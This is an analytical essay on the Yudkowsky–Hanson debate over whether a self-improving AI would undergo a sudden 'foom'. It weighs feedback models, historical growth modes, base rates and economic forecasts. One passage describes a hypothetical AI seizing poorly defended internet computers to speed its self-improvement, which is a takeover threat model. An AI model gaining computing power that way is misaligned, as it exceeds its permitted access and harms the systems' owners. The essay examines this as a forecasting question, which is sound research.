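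- In a cycle, the output of a process goes back in as its input, over and over. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons.
- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve. Newton's calculus did this for physics.
- In recursion, the process works on itself. Yudkowsky's simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code.

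An advance can be both far-reaching and recursive, but one doesn't imply the other. Calculus led to many other discoveries, but it was not a cycle, because no one could repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. Recursion can also achieve very little, as when a compiler optimizes itself. Suppose the compiler searches for improvements until it runs out of time, and its first pass makes it 20 percent faster. The faster version can search a little further, but if each gain is a fifth of the one before, the next version is 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and so on up to a limit of 25 percent.

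His main example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies down unless an outside source supplies neutrons, and if $k$ is above 1, it grows exponentially. Fermi had calculated that $k$ would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. It did, and with $k$ at 1.0006 the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would not have taken off. Smooth changes in the parts of a cycle can therefore abruptly change how it behaves.

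A reader called Tyrrell objected that Hanson had no reason to dispute any of this, and that the story didn't show where his reasoning went wrong. Tyrrell added that Fermi had a well-founded model and a precise prediction, which made Fermi look more like Hanson. Another reader disagreed, because Hanson was only fitting a rough trend to several historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no detailed model either. The second reader seems right on both points. The example shows that some feedback loops have thresholds, but not where an AI's threshold would be or whether it would be sharp.

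In 2013, Yudkowsky pointed out another detail of the reactor that matters for AI. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons from fission emerge after a delay. Without them, the Chicago pile would have had a $k$ of 0.9946 and could not have sustained itself, so the delayed neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If $k$ had been 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, roughly 1,200 times as fast as it did.

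A feedback loop's speed depends on how long each round takes, called its generation time, and on how much each round adds. Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Rewriting a scaffold meets this condition, but training a large successor meets it much less well.

### What happens when the loop closes

Yudkowsky expects an AI that can fully redesign itself to use its optimising ability to improve that same ability. Human inventors can't redesign the brains that do their optimising. The AI would also have something it couldn't change, at first its machine code and eventually the laws of physics, but these wouldn't do the optimising.

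He illustrates the difference with a bond. Suppose it cost $100 and pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If you reinvest it at the same rate, you have gained $10, $21 and $33.10. After fifty years, the totals are $500 and about $11,600. In symbols, the change is from

$$y = m \cdot t \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = m \cdot y$$

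where $y$ is the total return, $t$ is time and $m$ is a constant. The first equation gives a straight line and the second gives exponential growth. Yudkowsky warned that equations like these can't really describe a self-improving AI. He used them to explain why he wouldn't expect a process that feeds back into itself to go on behaving as it did before.

The obvious objection is that returns may diminish, with each further improvement requiring exponentially more work. Yudkowsky called this possibility the "intelligence fizzle" in his 2013 report. In that case, an AI that puts in work $w$ gets a return of $\log(w)$, and if it reinvests the return, it gets $\log(w + \log(w))$. With natural logarithms and $w = 1{,}000$, reinvestment raises the return from about 6.908 to 6.915, or about a tenth of one percent.

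Yudkowsky replies that he sees no sign of such steep diminishing returns in the record of hominid evolution. He argues that if evolution, working without foresight and under roughly constant selection pressure, kept improving brains at a steady or rising pace, then minds that get better at improving themselves should speed up. This is evidence against self-improvement petering out, at least up to the human level, provided that the difficulties of improving brains through evolution resemble those of improving AI through research.

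He also used the record to argue that a self-improving AI should either level off or improve explosively. For it to improve gradually, he argued, diminishing returns would have to be just the right strength.

This goes too far as a general claim about feedback. Suppose capability $y$ starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square root. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \sqrt{y} \quad \text{gives} \quad y = \left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)^2$$

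After 10 units of time $y$ is 36, and after 20 it is 121. It never levels off or explodes. Many other exponents below 1 give similar results, so gentle growth in this simple model doesn't require a precisely chosen exponent. Yudkowsky could answer that real progress is uneven, with insights and sudden gains in hardware that push an AI off any smooth path. That is a separate argument, and it depends on how large those jumps are.

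### Whether the old curves still apply

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters usually plot capability against time when they should plot the improvement in a product against the optimisation that went into it. An AI could move along this second curve much faster than people have, even if improvements are as hard to find as before.

Yudkowsky once put a version of this argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart in which computing power kept following the same trend, Moore's law, well past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the trend wouldn't change once minds like that were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going.

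Suppose that computing power doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and that the researchers then run on the computers they are improving. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and computing power becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that progress would be faster than the old trend, though he doesn't believe it as a forecast.

In economics, this kind of argument is called the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes of a pattern, because the pattern may not hold if those causes change.

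Hanson replies that people get the underlying causes wrong. Psychologists have found that people who estimate a project's length from its details are usually too optimistic, and that estimates based on how long similar projects took are more accurate. They call this second approach taking the outside view, and Hanson applies it by looking at past accelerations in growth.

Yudkowsky objects that the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, has beaten the inside view for things like Christmas shopping, where this year closely resembles last year. When a new case differs more from the old cases than they do from each other, he expects only "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own set of comparisons. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own model makes only qualitative predictions.

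His position allows some extrapolation. He accepted that a series of drugs each adding five IQ points might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, because the basic arrangement would stay in place.

This premise is in some tension with Yudkowsky's use of the hominid record. If past curves are unreliable once minds redesign themselves, evolution's curve may be unreliable too. Yudkowsky can coherently reply that he takes from evolution only how hard improvements are to find, not how long they took. But he agrees that this difficulty almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and AIs, so evolution is only a rough guide to it.

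On balance, his argument shows that an old growth rate need not persist, but not what the new rate would be. The folded version of Moore's law also leaves out anything that doesn't speed up along with the researchers, such as building factories and running physical experiments.

### Ability and wisdom

Hanson objected that an AI might be able to change its design but lack the wisdom to do so usefully, and this objection doesn't depend on fossils or farming. At the end of *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, he concluded that an innovation supplying only the ability to make such changes might not be among the most dramatic.

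Surgeons can already alter a living human brain, but nobody knows which alterations would make a person a better scientist. This would still be true if brain surgery were perfectly safe and precise.

Yudkowsky largely agrees. He wrote that a weak AI with access to its own code would do nothing with it, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also pointed to Lenat's Eurisko, which made a few useful changes to its own rules and then stopped making progress. Eurisko clearly seems to have had the ability to change itself but not the wisdom to use it well.

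He therefore placed the decisive moment later, when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do and can rewrite the standard textbook on artificial intelligence as well as its own source code. He guessed, "untrustworthily, but I don't know what else to trust", that this would happen at about the point where the AI's architecture could handle whatever humans can handle.

If the important step is becoming a good AI researcher, then access to one's own code is only one requirement. An AI would also need knowledge, experiments and judgement about which ideas are worth trying. All of these can build up gradually, and human researchers share them with one another. Self-redesign might still make a large difference once they are in place, but when and how quickly it did so would depend on them.

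Yudkowsky has a reply that doesn't require the AI to become wiser. An AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many, and suddenly have ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the work would take five years, and each later improvement would run on far more hardware. This is a plausible way for slow progress to speed up, but the cause would be the extra hardware, and the AI would already have to be making useful improvements to itself.

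### How Yudkowsky's position has moved

In 2008, Yudkowsky called self-redesign the "sharpest break with the past" among his reasons to expect a sudden takeoff, but even then he said it was far from the only one. He noted that human intelligence had been a break with the past, though humans had not rewritten their own brains.

By 2013 he had broadened the question to the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI could reinvest by improving its algorithms or by getting faster or larger hardware, though he still thought that better algorithms would matter most. The trigger could be a breakthrough by human researchers, or someone spending an unprecedented amount on computing power.

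He had also become less definite about speed. In 2008, "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In the 2013 report, the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He presented the returns on reinvestment as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

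In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that reached a superhuman level within days by playing against itself. Human engineers had designed its learning algorithm, which stayed fixed throughout. Yudkowsky remarked that Go programs had advanced very fast without self-improvement, so something that looks like a foom might not need it.

The example supports his view that capability can rise abruptly and that a better design can matter more than accumulated human knowledge, at least in a game with clear rules and an easy way to practise. But it weakens his claim that removing the protected level plays a special role. If an AI with a fixed learning algorithm can improve that quickly, then self-redesign could cause a sudden rise in capability but is not necessary for one.

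## Many growth factors, few accelerations

Hanson's main reason for doubting a foom is historical and has little to do with how AIs work. The argument that Hanson made in 2013 has four steps, and each can be questioned separately:

1. Over the last few million years, many dozens of growth factors have come and gone, or become more or less important.
2. Only three times has the overall growth rate risen greatly, suddenly and lastingly: with humans, farming and industry.
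3. So one more factor probably won't cause another such rise, unless our categories for growth factors mark it as unusually likely to.
4. Those categories should mostly come from the economics of growth.

Hanson wants to use the last three accelerations to set a starting probability, which evidence about self-redesign could raise or lower. He doesn't think any hidden law forces the next acceleration to resemble them.

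### The growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He measured output by how many people it could have supported at subsistence level. His preferred model has three growth modes:

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before | Rise in output due to the mode |
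|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | over 580-fold so far |

For hunting, the "mode before" is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The row for industry looks odd, because world output actually doubles about every fifteen years, and 2020 was still two decades away when Hanson wrote. Both numbers come from the way he lets one mode give way to the next. If the old mode alone would produce $x$ and the new one $y$, total output is

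$$\left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$, the outputs of the two modes add up. With a large $a$, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sharp. With $a$ close to zero, the modes help each other and the switch is slow. The best fit has $a = 2.4$ for the switch to farming and $a = 0.094$ for the switch to industry. On this model, the world economy was only halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, and growth should keep rising towards a doubling every six years. In 2023 Hanson still gave the doubling time as fifteen years, so there is no obvious sign of this rise yet.

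If the modes are added together, Hanson needs four of them to fit the data. The extra mode doubles every 58 years and becomes dominant around 1730, but he couldn't easily say what it corresponds to. He thought it only smoothed the switch between modes. So even the number of accelerations depends a little on the formula used to combine the modes.

Hanson calls the switches sudden because each took much less time than output had previously taken to double. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. He considered textbook examples of great innovations, such as fire, writing, computers and plastics, far less potent than whatever caused these switches. Even the switch to industry took centuries, so this record counts more heavily against Yudkowsky's fast version of foom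 than against an acceleration that takes decades.

In 2013 Hanson said that all three events seem mainly due to better ways of sharing innovations. His evidence for industry is in the growth-modes paper, where he reasoned that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at its own fast rate, well before it dominates. Scientific publishing fits this pattern. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was taking around a century to double. Perhaps the key to industry was that specialists could pass knowledge to one another in words, whereas earlier innovations had mostly spread as seeds and tools from one neighbour to the next. Hanson said the evidence suggests this "only weakly".

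If he is right about sharing, self-redesign isn't an obvious candidate for a fourth event, because it is a way of making innovations rather than sharing them. The ability to copy a trained AI, along with everything it has learned, would be a better candidate. But people can copy an AI whether or not it can redesign itself.

### What the base rate comes to

Hanson never said how many "many dozens" is, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there have been 60 growth factors and three of them caused accelerations. A new factor about which we know nothing else would then have a 5 percent chance of causing one, or odds of 1 to 19.

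Evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the factor causes an acceleration}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it does not}}$$

So to reach even odds, evidence that architecture is special has to be 19 times as likely if self-redesign causes an acceleration as if it doesn't. To reach 90 percent, which is odds of 9 to 1, the evidence has to favour acceleration by 171 to 1. Other counts of the factors give other answers:

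| Factors counted | Starting chance | Starting odds | Evidence needed for even odds | Evidence needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3% | 1 to 11 | 11 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 60 | 5% | 1 to 19 | 19 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| 100 | 3% | about 1 to 32 | about 32 to 1 | 291 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 999 to 1 | 8,991 to 1 |

The last row is included because Hanson's growth-modes paper refers to "thousands of large changes" in the world economy, of which only a handful were fundamental. Nobody has a rule for what counts as one factor. Printing could be one factor, four factors (paper, ink, metal type and the press), or part of a single "better communication" factor that also includes writing and the telegraph. The count can therefore range from 36 to 100 or more, depending on how finely someone divides the factors.

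The number of accelerations is also uncertain. In the 2008 article, Hanson wrote that the next one would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth", depending on how you count. Successes and failures are also counted differently. "Farming" counts as one success even though it includes many innovations, such as tame animals, stored grain and irrigation, while the failures on the list are mostly single inventions.

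Suppose all three accelerating factors share some trait. That trait would improve the odds from 19 to 1 against to even only if just three of the other 57 factors had it too, so that half of the factors with the trait caused accelerations. Hanson's own favourite trait, better sharing of innovations, would probably fail this test. Writing, printing, postal services, the telegraph, the telephone, radio and the internet all improved sharing, and he counts none of them as an acceleration. Adding these seven to the three accelerating factors gives ten factors with the trait, of which only 30 percent caused accelerations.

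Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the factors were independent draws from one population, three successes in 60 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent for the true rate.

Yudkowsky therefore needs substantial evidence, but not an impossible amount. If there are between 36 and 100 growth factors, a well-tested causal model or a few clear experiments could supply that evidence. If there are thousands, hardly any argument could. But most factors on such a long list would be much narrower than the ability to redesign a mind, and it isn't clear why its starting odds should be based on them.

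### One curve or three steps

All of this assumes that the accelerations were separate events. The main alternative is that growth has been speeding up all along, because a larger economy produces more new ideas. On this view each doubling tends to take less time than the one before, and if you extend the curve it reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and forecast, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

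In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tested the idea on economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A single accelerating curve fits the data closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. He then added random shocks to the model, to allow for plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, which Roodman takes as a sign that something will have to change.

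In the test most useful for Hanson's purposes, Roodman fit the model to the data up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next data point. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range based on data up to 1700. The next two points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three given points in a row would all be that high only about once in a thousand times. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past. His work is the most careful case for a single curve, but this result partly supports at least one of Hanson's steps.

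A single curve also fits the recent past badly. Four of Roodman's data points since 1990 are surprisingly low. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth fell well behind the accelerating trend during the twentieth century, and Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) puts the break at around 1960.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several datasets, including archaeological ones, and found very little support for a long accelerating trend. He thought a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well. But his main finding was that most of the early data are extremely unreliable. For example, the population figures the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

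In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show any acceleration, since a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would change the conclusion. But he didn't think this favoured steps, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit that period terribly. He suspected that people take the steps seriously mainly because everyone has heard of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

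Christiano also pointed out that a model with more adjustable numbers will fit better whether or not it is true. Hanson's paper reports an average error of 1.7 percent for his three modes and 10 percent for the best single accelerating curve. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has two or three, so its lower error is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson's model does fit the period after 1500 better than sharp steps would, because its switch to industry is so slow, but that slowness also makes the switch look less like a sudden event.

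Hanson's early data are also thin. He took most of his output figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population estimates. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two data points, population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. These imply an average of one doubling about every 220,000 years, close to the figure in the table, but two points can't show whether growth between them was steady. From 10,000 BC on, his series relies on a reference work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that many later studies also use. In a passage Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admit that they occasionally made numbers up.

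Hanson tested his model in two ways. When he fitted it only to data up to 1900, the version with four modes predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it rose 37-fold. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise, because it dated the switch to industry too late. *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the other test. If hunting was one long mode, the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists used to place 50,000 years ago should not have happened. He cited new finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, which suggest that the change was gradual. He admitted that data on these periods are "pretty poor".

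The evidence for the three events is therefore uneven. The acceleration from industry is well documented, although economists disagree about how abrupt it was, and the one from farming is plausible. Hanson didn't measure an acceleration for the first event, the arrival of humans. He compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, which he says aren't directly comparable. Leaving that event out gives two events in 60, or odds of 1 to 29.

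If growth followed a single curve, acceleration would be the normal result of an economy getting larger, and there would be no short list of factors that caused it. The calculation behind Hanson's 5 percent would then no longer apply. This wouldn't help Yudkowsky's case much, though, since no single factor would have been decisive in the past.

### One cause or several

The calculation also assumes that each acceleration came from one factor. Hanson sometimes wrote this way himself, as in the 2008 article, where one innovation led to agriculture and another to industry. But in his growth-modes paper he suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Even a good steam engine might then have done little for a small, scattered population.

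Hanson had an economic reason to doubt single causes. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that to make the whole economy grow very fast, a technology must greatly raise the return on the worst project that anyone still invests in. A technology that makes only a few good projects much better won't do this, because investors use up most of the extra return racing to be first. The technology has to improve almost every kind of capital. He wrote that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

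Hanson found no technology in history that seemed to meet this condition, but he thought the accumulation of all new technologies might still bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of the three accelerations needed five factors together. Then 15 of the 60 factors contributed to an acceleration, and a new factor has a 25 percent chance of contributing to one. But none of the 15 caused an acceleration alone. This helps the case that self-redesign will be part of a larger acceleration that also involves more chips and more data, but not the case for the basement scenario, in which one project takes off with whatever it has at hand.

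Yudkowsky could reply that if everything else an acceleration needs is already in place, adding the last missing ingredient will set it off. That ingredient will look decisive, even though it couldn't have done anything by itself a century earlier. For an AI that can redesign itself, the other ingredients might be cheap computers and a large body of published research. We can't tell from past growth factors whether these are enough.

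### One AI and the world economy

Hanson compares foom with changes in world growth because an AI that took over the world would show up as a sudden, large and lasting rise in the growth of the world's capacities. That fairly describes the end result. But his argument with Yudkowsky is about how fast one AI can improve, and a part of the economy can behave very differently from the whole.

In the growth-modes paper, Hanson notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the rest, but almost always slow down as the size of the total economy limits them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling in power every one to two years for decades, while world output still doubled about every fifteen years. So a burst of very fast growth in one AI's abilities would not be unusual by historical standards, but the whole economy has rarely sped up to match its fastest part.

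Christiano gave an example of how it could, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. When that part makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He thought this was a plausible path for AI, though too gradual for what he called a fast takeoff.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias raised a different problem of scale. No blacksmith invented industry and used it to take over the world, but some countries that industrialised early gained large advantages over others, and Europe as a whole more or less did invent industry and take over the world with it. We can't tell from world growth rates whether an AI project is more like a blacksmith, a country or a continent, because the rates would look the same in each case.

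A leap in AI capability may also not show up in world output. The economists Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. The economist Charles Jones also expects rapid progress in AI but only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to a summary of his views in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. He thinks GDP is a poor guide to how far technology has advanced along different possible paths, and argues that, given a choice between two possible futures, we should often prefer the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

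If these economists are right, an AI could improve enormously while world output grew at 5 percent a year, and Hanson's record would show no new growth mode. In that case, his base rate is decent evidence about whether the world economy will suddenly speed up, but much weaker evidence about whether one AI can suddenly improve.

### Reference classes and tested abstractions

Yudkowsky's main objection is that this is "reference class tennis". His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a LessWrong user who put the intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and said that this class has a success rate of 0 percent. Hanson puts the same event among past changes in growth. He describes Yudkowsky's own class as basic changes to the world's best optimisation process, mainly natural selection and the arrival of humans. Both changed everything,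 so that class has a success rate of 100 percent.

The same future event therefore gets a starting probability of 0, 5 or 100 percent, depending on who chooses the reference class. Yudkowsky would rather drop the comparisons and discuss how a particular design would work. He says he can do this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom even when they disagree.

The obvious defect in his own class is that it contains two successes and no failures. A class chosen by looking for great successes will always score well. Hanson at least tries to count the factors that failed.

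Hanson answers the complaint about choice by leaving the choice to growth economists. He proposes reviewing their many models and the cases they have applied them to, and noting what seemed to raise or lower growth, and where. This would also show which categories have proved useful. Only then would he ask which past cases a self-improving AI most resembles. He says that almost any worldwide growth process can count as optimisation, so whether a change to it is "basic" depends on Yudkowsky's personal judgement.

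Starting with economists' categories is a good safeguard, because economists settled on them long before this dispute and had no stake in it. But they tested the categories on economies in which people did the inventing. The categories can work well there and still leave out whatever matters most when machines do it, so their fit still needs to be checked.

Another reader on Overcoming Bias thought the two men were disagreeing about assumptions. Economists could easily model a foom, this reader said, though the assumptions would be unusual. Someone could write a model that produces a foom for some parameter values but not others, and both sides could then argue about the values.

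Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour, as advanced AI might allow. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process. Hanson had already reached a similar result. He calculated that machine intelligence could raise world growth from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, in a passage that a reader of *Testing My Growth Model* quoted to him.

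The tested categories do mark AI as special, as Hanson required, but they do so because machines could do the work of people. An AI could do that work with a mind architecture that never changes, so self-redesign qualifies on the same grounds only if it counts as a way of replacing human researchers. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks that fully automating research and development would be enough for explosive growth even if people still made most goods, though he says most growth models assume that machines do both the research and the production.

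Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups remain far apart because they start from different beliefs about the world, and perhaps not because they disagree about AI.

### Extrapolating the trend

Hanson also uses his record to forecast the next growth mode. If it is faster than industry by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. In one example, he has the change first become noticeable in 2041. Within six years, output would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

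He was much less sure about the date. Two of the dates from his preferred model, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and the others ranged from 2067 to 2120. Karnofsky thinks the forecast is a reasonable best guess, but he sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He also points out that an explosion this century is plausible whether growth follows one accelerating curve or a series of steps.

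Hanson's forecasts have become more cautious. In *Testing My Growth Model* he expected a change within a century or so, taking about five years, after which the economy would double every month or faster. In 2023 he forecast a decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI, perhaps in the form of brain emulations.

Hanson expects another acceleration and expects AI to cause it, which limits the base-rate argument. The 5 percent chance can't apply to AI as a whole, only to self-redesign. AI also brings other new things, including cheap copying, high speed and workers that can be bought in any number. Hanson's position is consistent, but it means the two men agree more than their debate suggests. They still disagree about which feature of AI will matter, how fast the change will be, and whether one project will keep the gains.

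*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, whose author shares Yudkowsky's worries, challenges the extrapolation itself. It asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. We would answer by working out what the explosion does, and nobody would object that the bomb can't do its damage in minutes because past economic transitions took much longer. The author can't find a rule for when to extrapolate from growth modes, and suspects that people first work out what will happen and then decide whether the trend is relevant.

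Hanson replied that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would go, and was only appealing to uncertainty. The critic answered that designs capable of planning almost anything must exist, that they are probably simple, and that there is no reason to think the path to them is long.

I would side with neither entirely

The bomb example works because physicists have an excellent model of explosions. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI improving itself, and without one, a rough trend is better than nothing. But the critic is right that we can't use the trend to rule out a mechanism just because it would be faster than anything before it.

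In the same 2023 post, Hanson listed what a foom would take. One AI venture would have to find a single extremely potent innovation and keep other ventures from using it throughout the explosion. The resulting system would have to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems and have its own plans and goals. He also recalled that about every thirty years since the 1930s, people have feared that machines would rapidly take over all jobs, and have been wrong each time. His critic thinks we can learn nothing from these false alarms, because those machines were well below the ability level where the danger starts.

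After reading a passage of Yudkowsky's 2013 report, Hanson agreed that architecture was Yudkowsky's main reason to expect one project to outgrow the rest, but wrote that he hadn't seen architecture as that important. He told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would influence his view, especially evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

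## Whether older growth factors also improved themselves

Better tools have always helped people make better tools, and farming fed the people who went on to improve farming. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's redesign of itself would be new because it would be recursive: each improvement would also improve whatever makes the next one. But if older growth factors were recursive too, recursion alone can't explain why this one should be exceptional. Yudkowsky would have to show that an AI's recursion differs from the kind already in Hanson's record.

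### People and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) describes a model in which people produce ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. The model relies on the fact that inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

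Output $Y$ depends on the level of technology $A$ and the population $p$, with the amount of land fixed:

$$Y = A p^{\alpha} \qquad \text{so income per person is} \qquad y = A p^{\alpha - 1}$$

Since $\alpha$ is below 1, adding people to the same land makes each of them poorer. Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above some level $\bar{y}$ and shrinks when income is below it, so population settles at

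$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe his theory's central hypothesis that, before industrialization, better technology made people richer only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population.

The other half is the production of ideas. If $g$ is each person's research productivity, then technology and population grow at the rates

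$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, p$$

When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles as well, so growth is faster than exponential.

In Kremer's model, $g$ stays constant, so nobody gets better at thinking. Growth accelerates only because there are more people to think. On this account, a loop can speed up growth for thousands of years without changing what Yudkowsky calls the protected level.

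Kremer's population estimates fit this pattern until recently:

| From | World population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |

In estimates spanning a million years, each additional billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual population growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the early figures and argues that the model may no longer predict accelerating growth when newer data are used for one key parameter. It also argues that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before industrialization.

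Kremer's second test depends less on those figures. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions. The regions with more land started with more people, so their technology should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania had about the same density as Australia but lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

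There is a 1 in 24 chance that four regions would rank in the same order for technology as for land area by luck. The match is decent evidence, but the regions also differed in their climates, crops and animals. The model's prediction for the Americas, 0.056 people per square kilometre, is also less than a sixth of Kremer's own estimate. I take the test as support for a loop between people and ideas, but not for its exact strength.

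### Why the population loop weakened

Births can speed up only so much, so as ideas arrived faster, population growth couldn't keep up and income per person rose. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes how living standards rose very little for thousands of years, then increased dramatically in less than two centuries. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough. At that point, more ideas no longer lead to more people.

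Families may have shrunk mainly because of rising demand for human capital (people's skills and education), rather than rising wealth. Galor (2012), in *The Demographic Transition*, concludes that this demand was the main trigger, as it gave parents a reason to have fewer children and invest more in each. According to Galor (2006), in *Human Capital, Fertility and Growth*, this let economies turn more of their technological progress into income per person. Technology kept improving, but less of the improvement went into producing more inventors.

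The loop between population size and population growth now works very differently. Kremer's straight-line relationship would imply growth of about 4.3 percent a year at the 2024 population of 8.2 billion, but growth had already fallen below 1 percent a year by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The UN (2024) expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

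Could technology have kept accelerating without more people? Kremer considers this using a more general equation, which he takes from Jones and extends:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\, p^{\psi} A^{\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ measures how much existing technology helps people invent more of it, and $\psi$ measures how much extra people help. If population contributed nothing to the historical acceleration, $\phi$ would have to be about 4 to explain it. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so with $\phi = 4$ its growth rate would have risen eightfold, but nothing like that happened.

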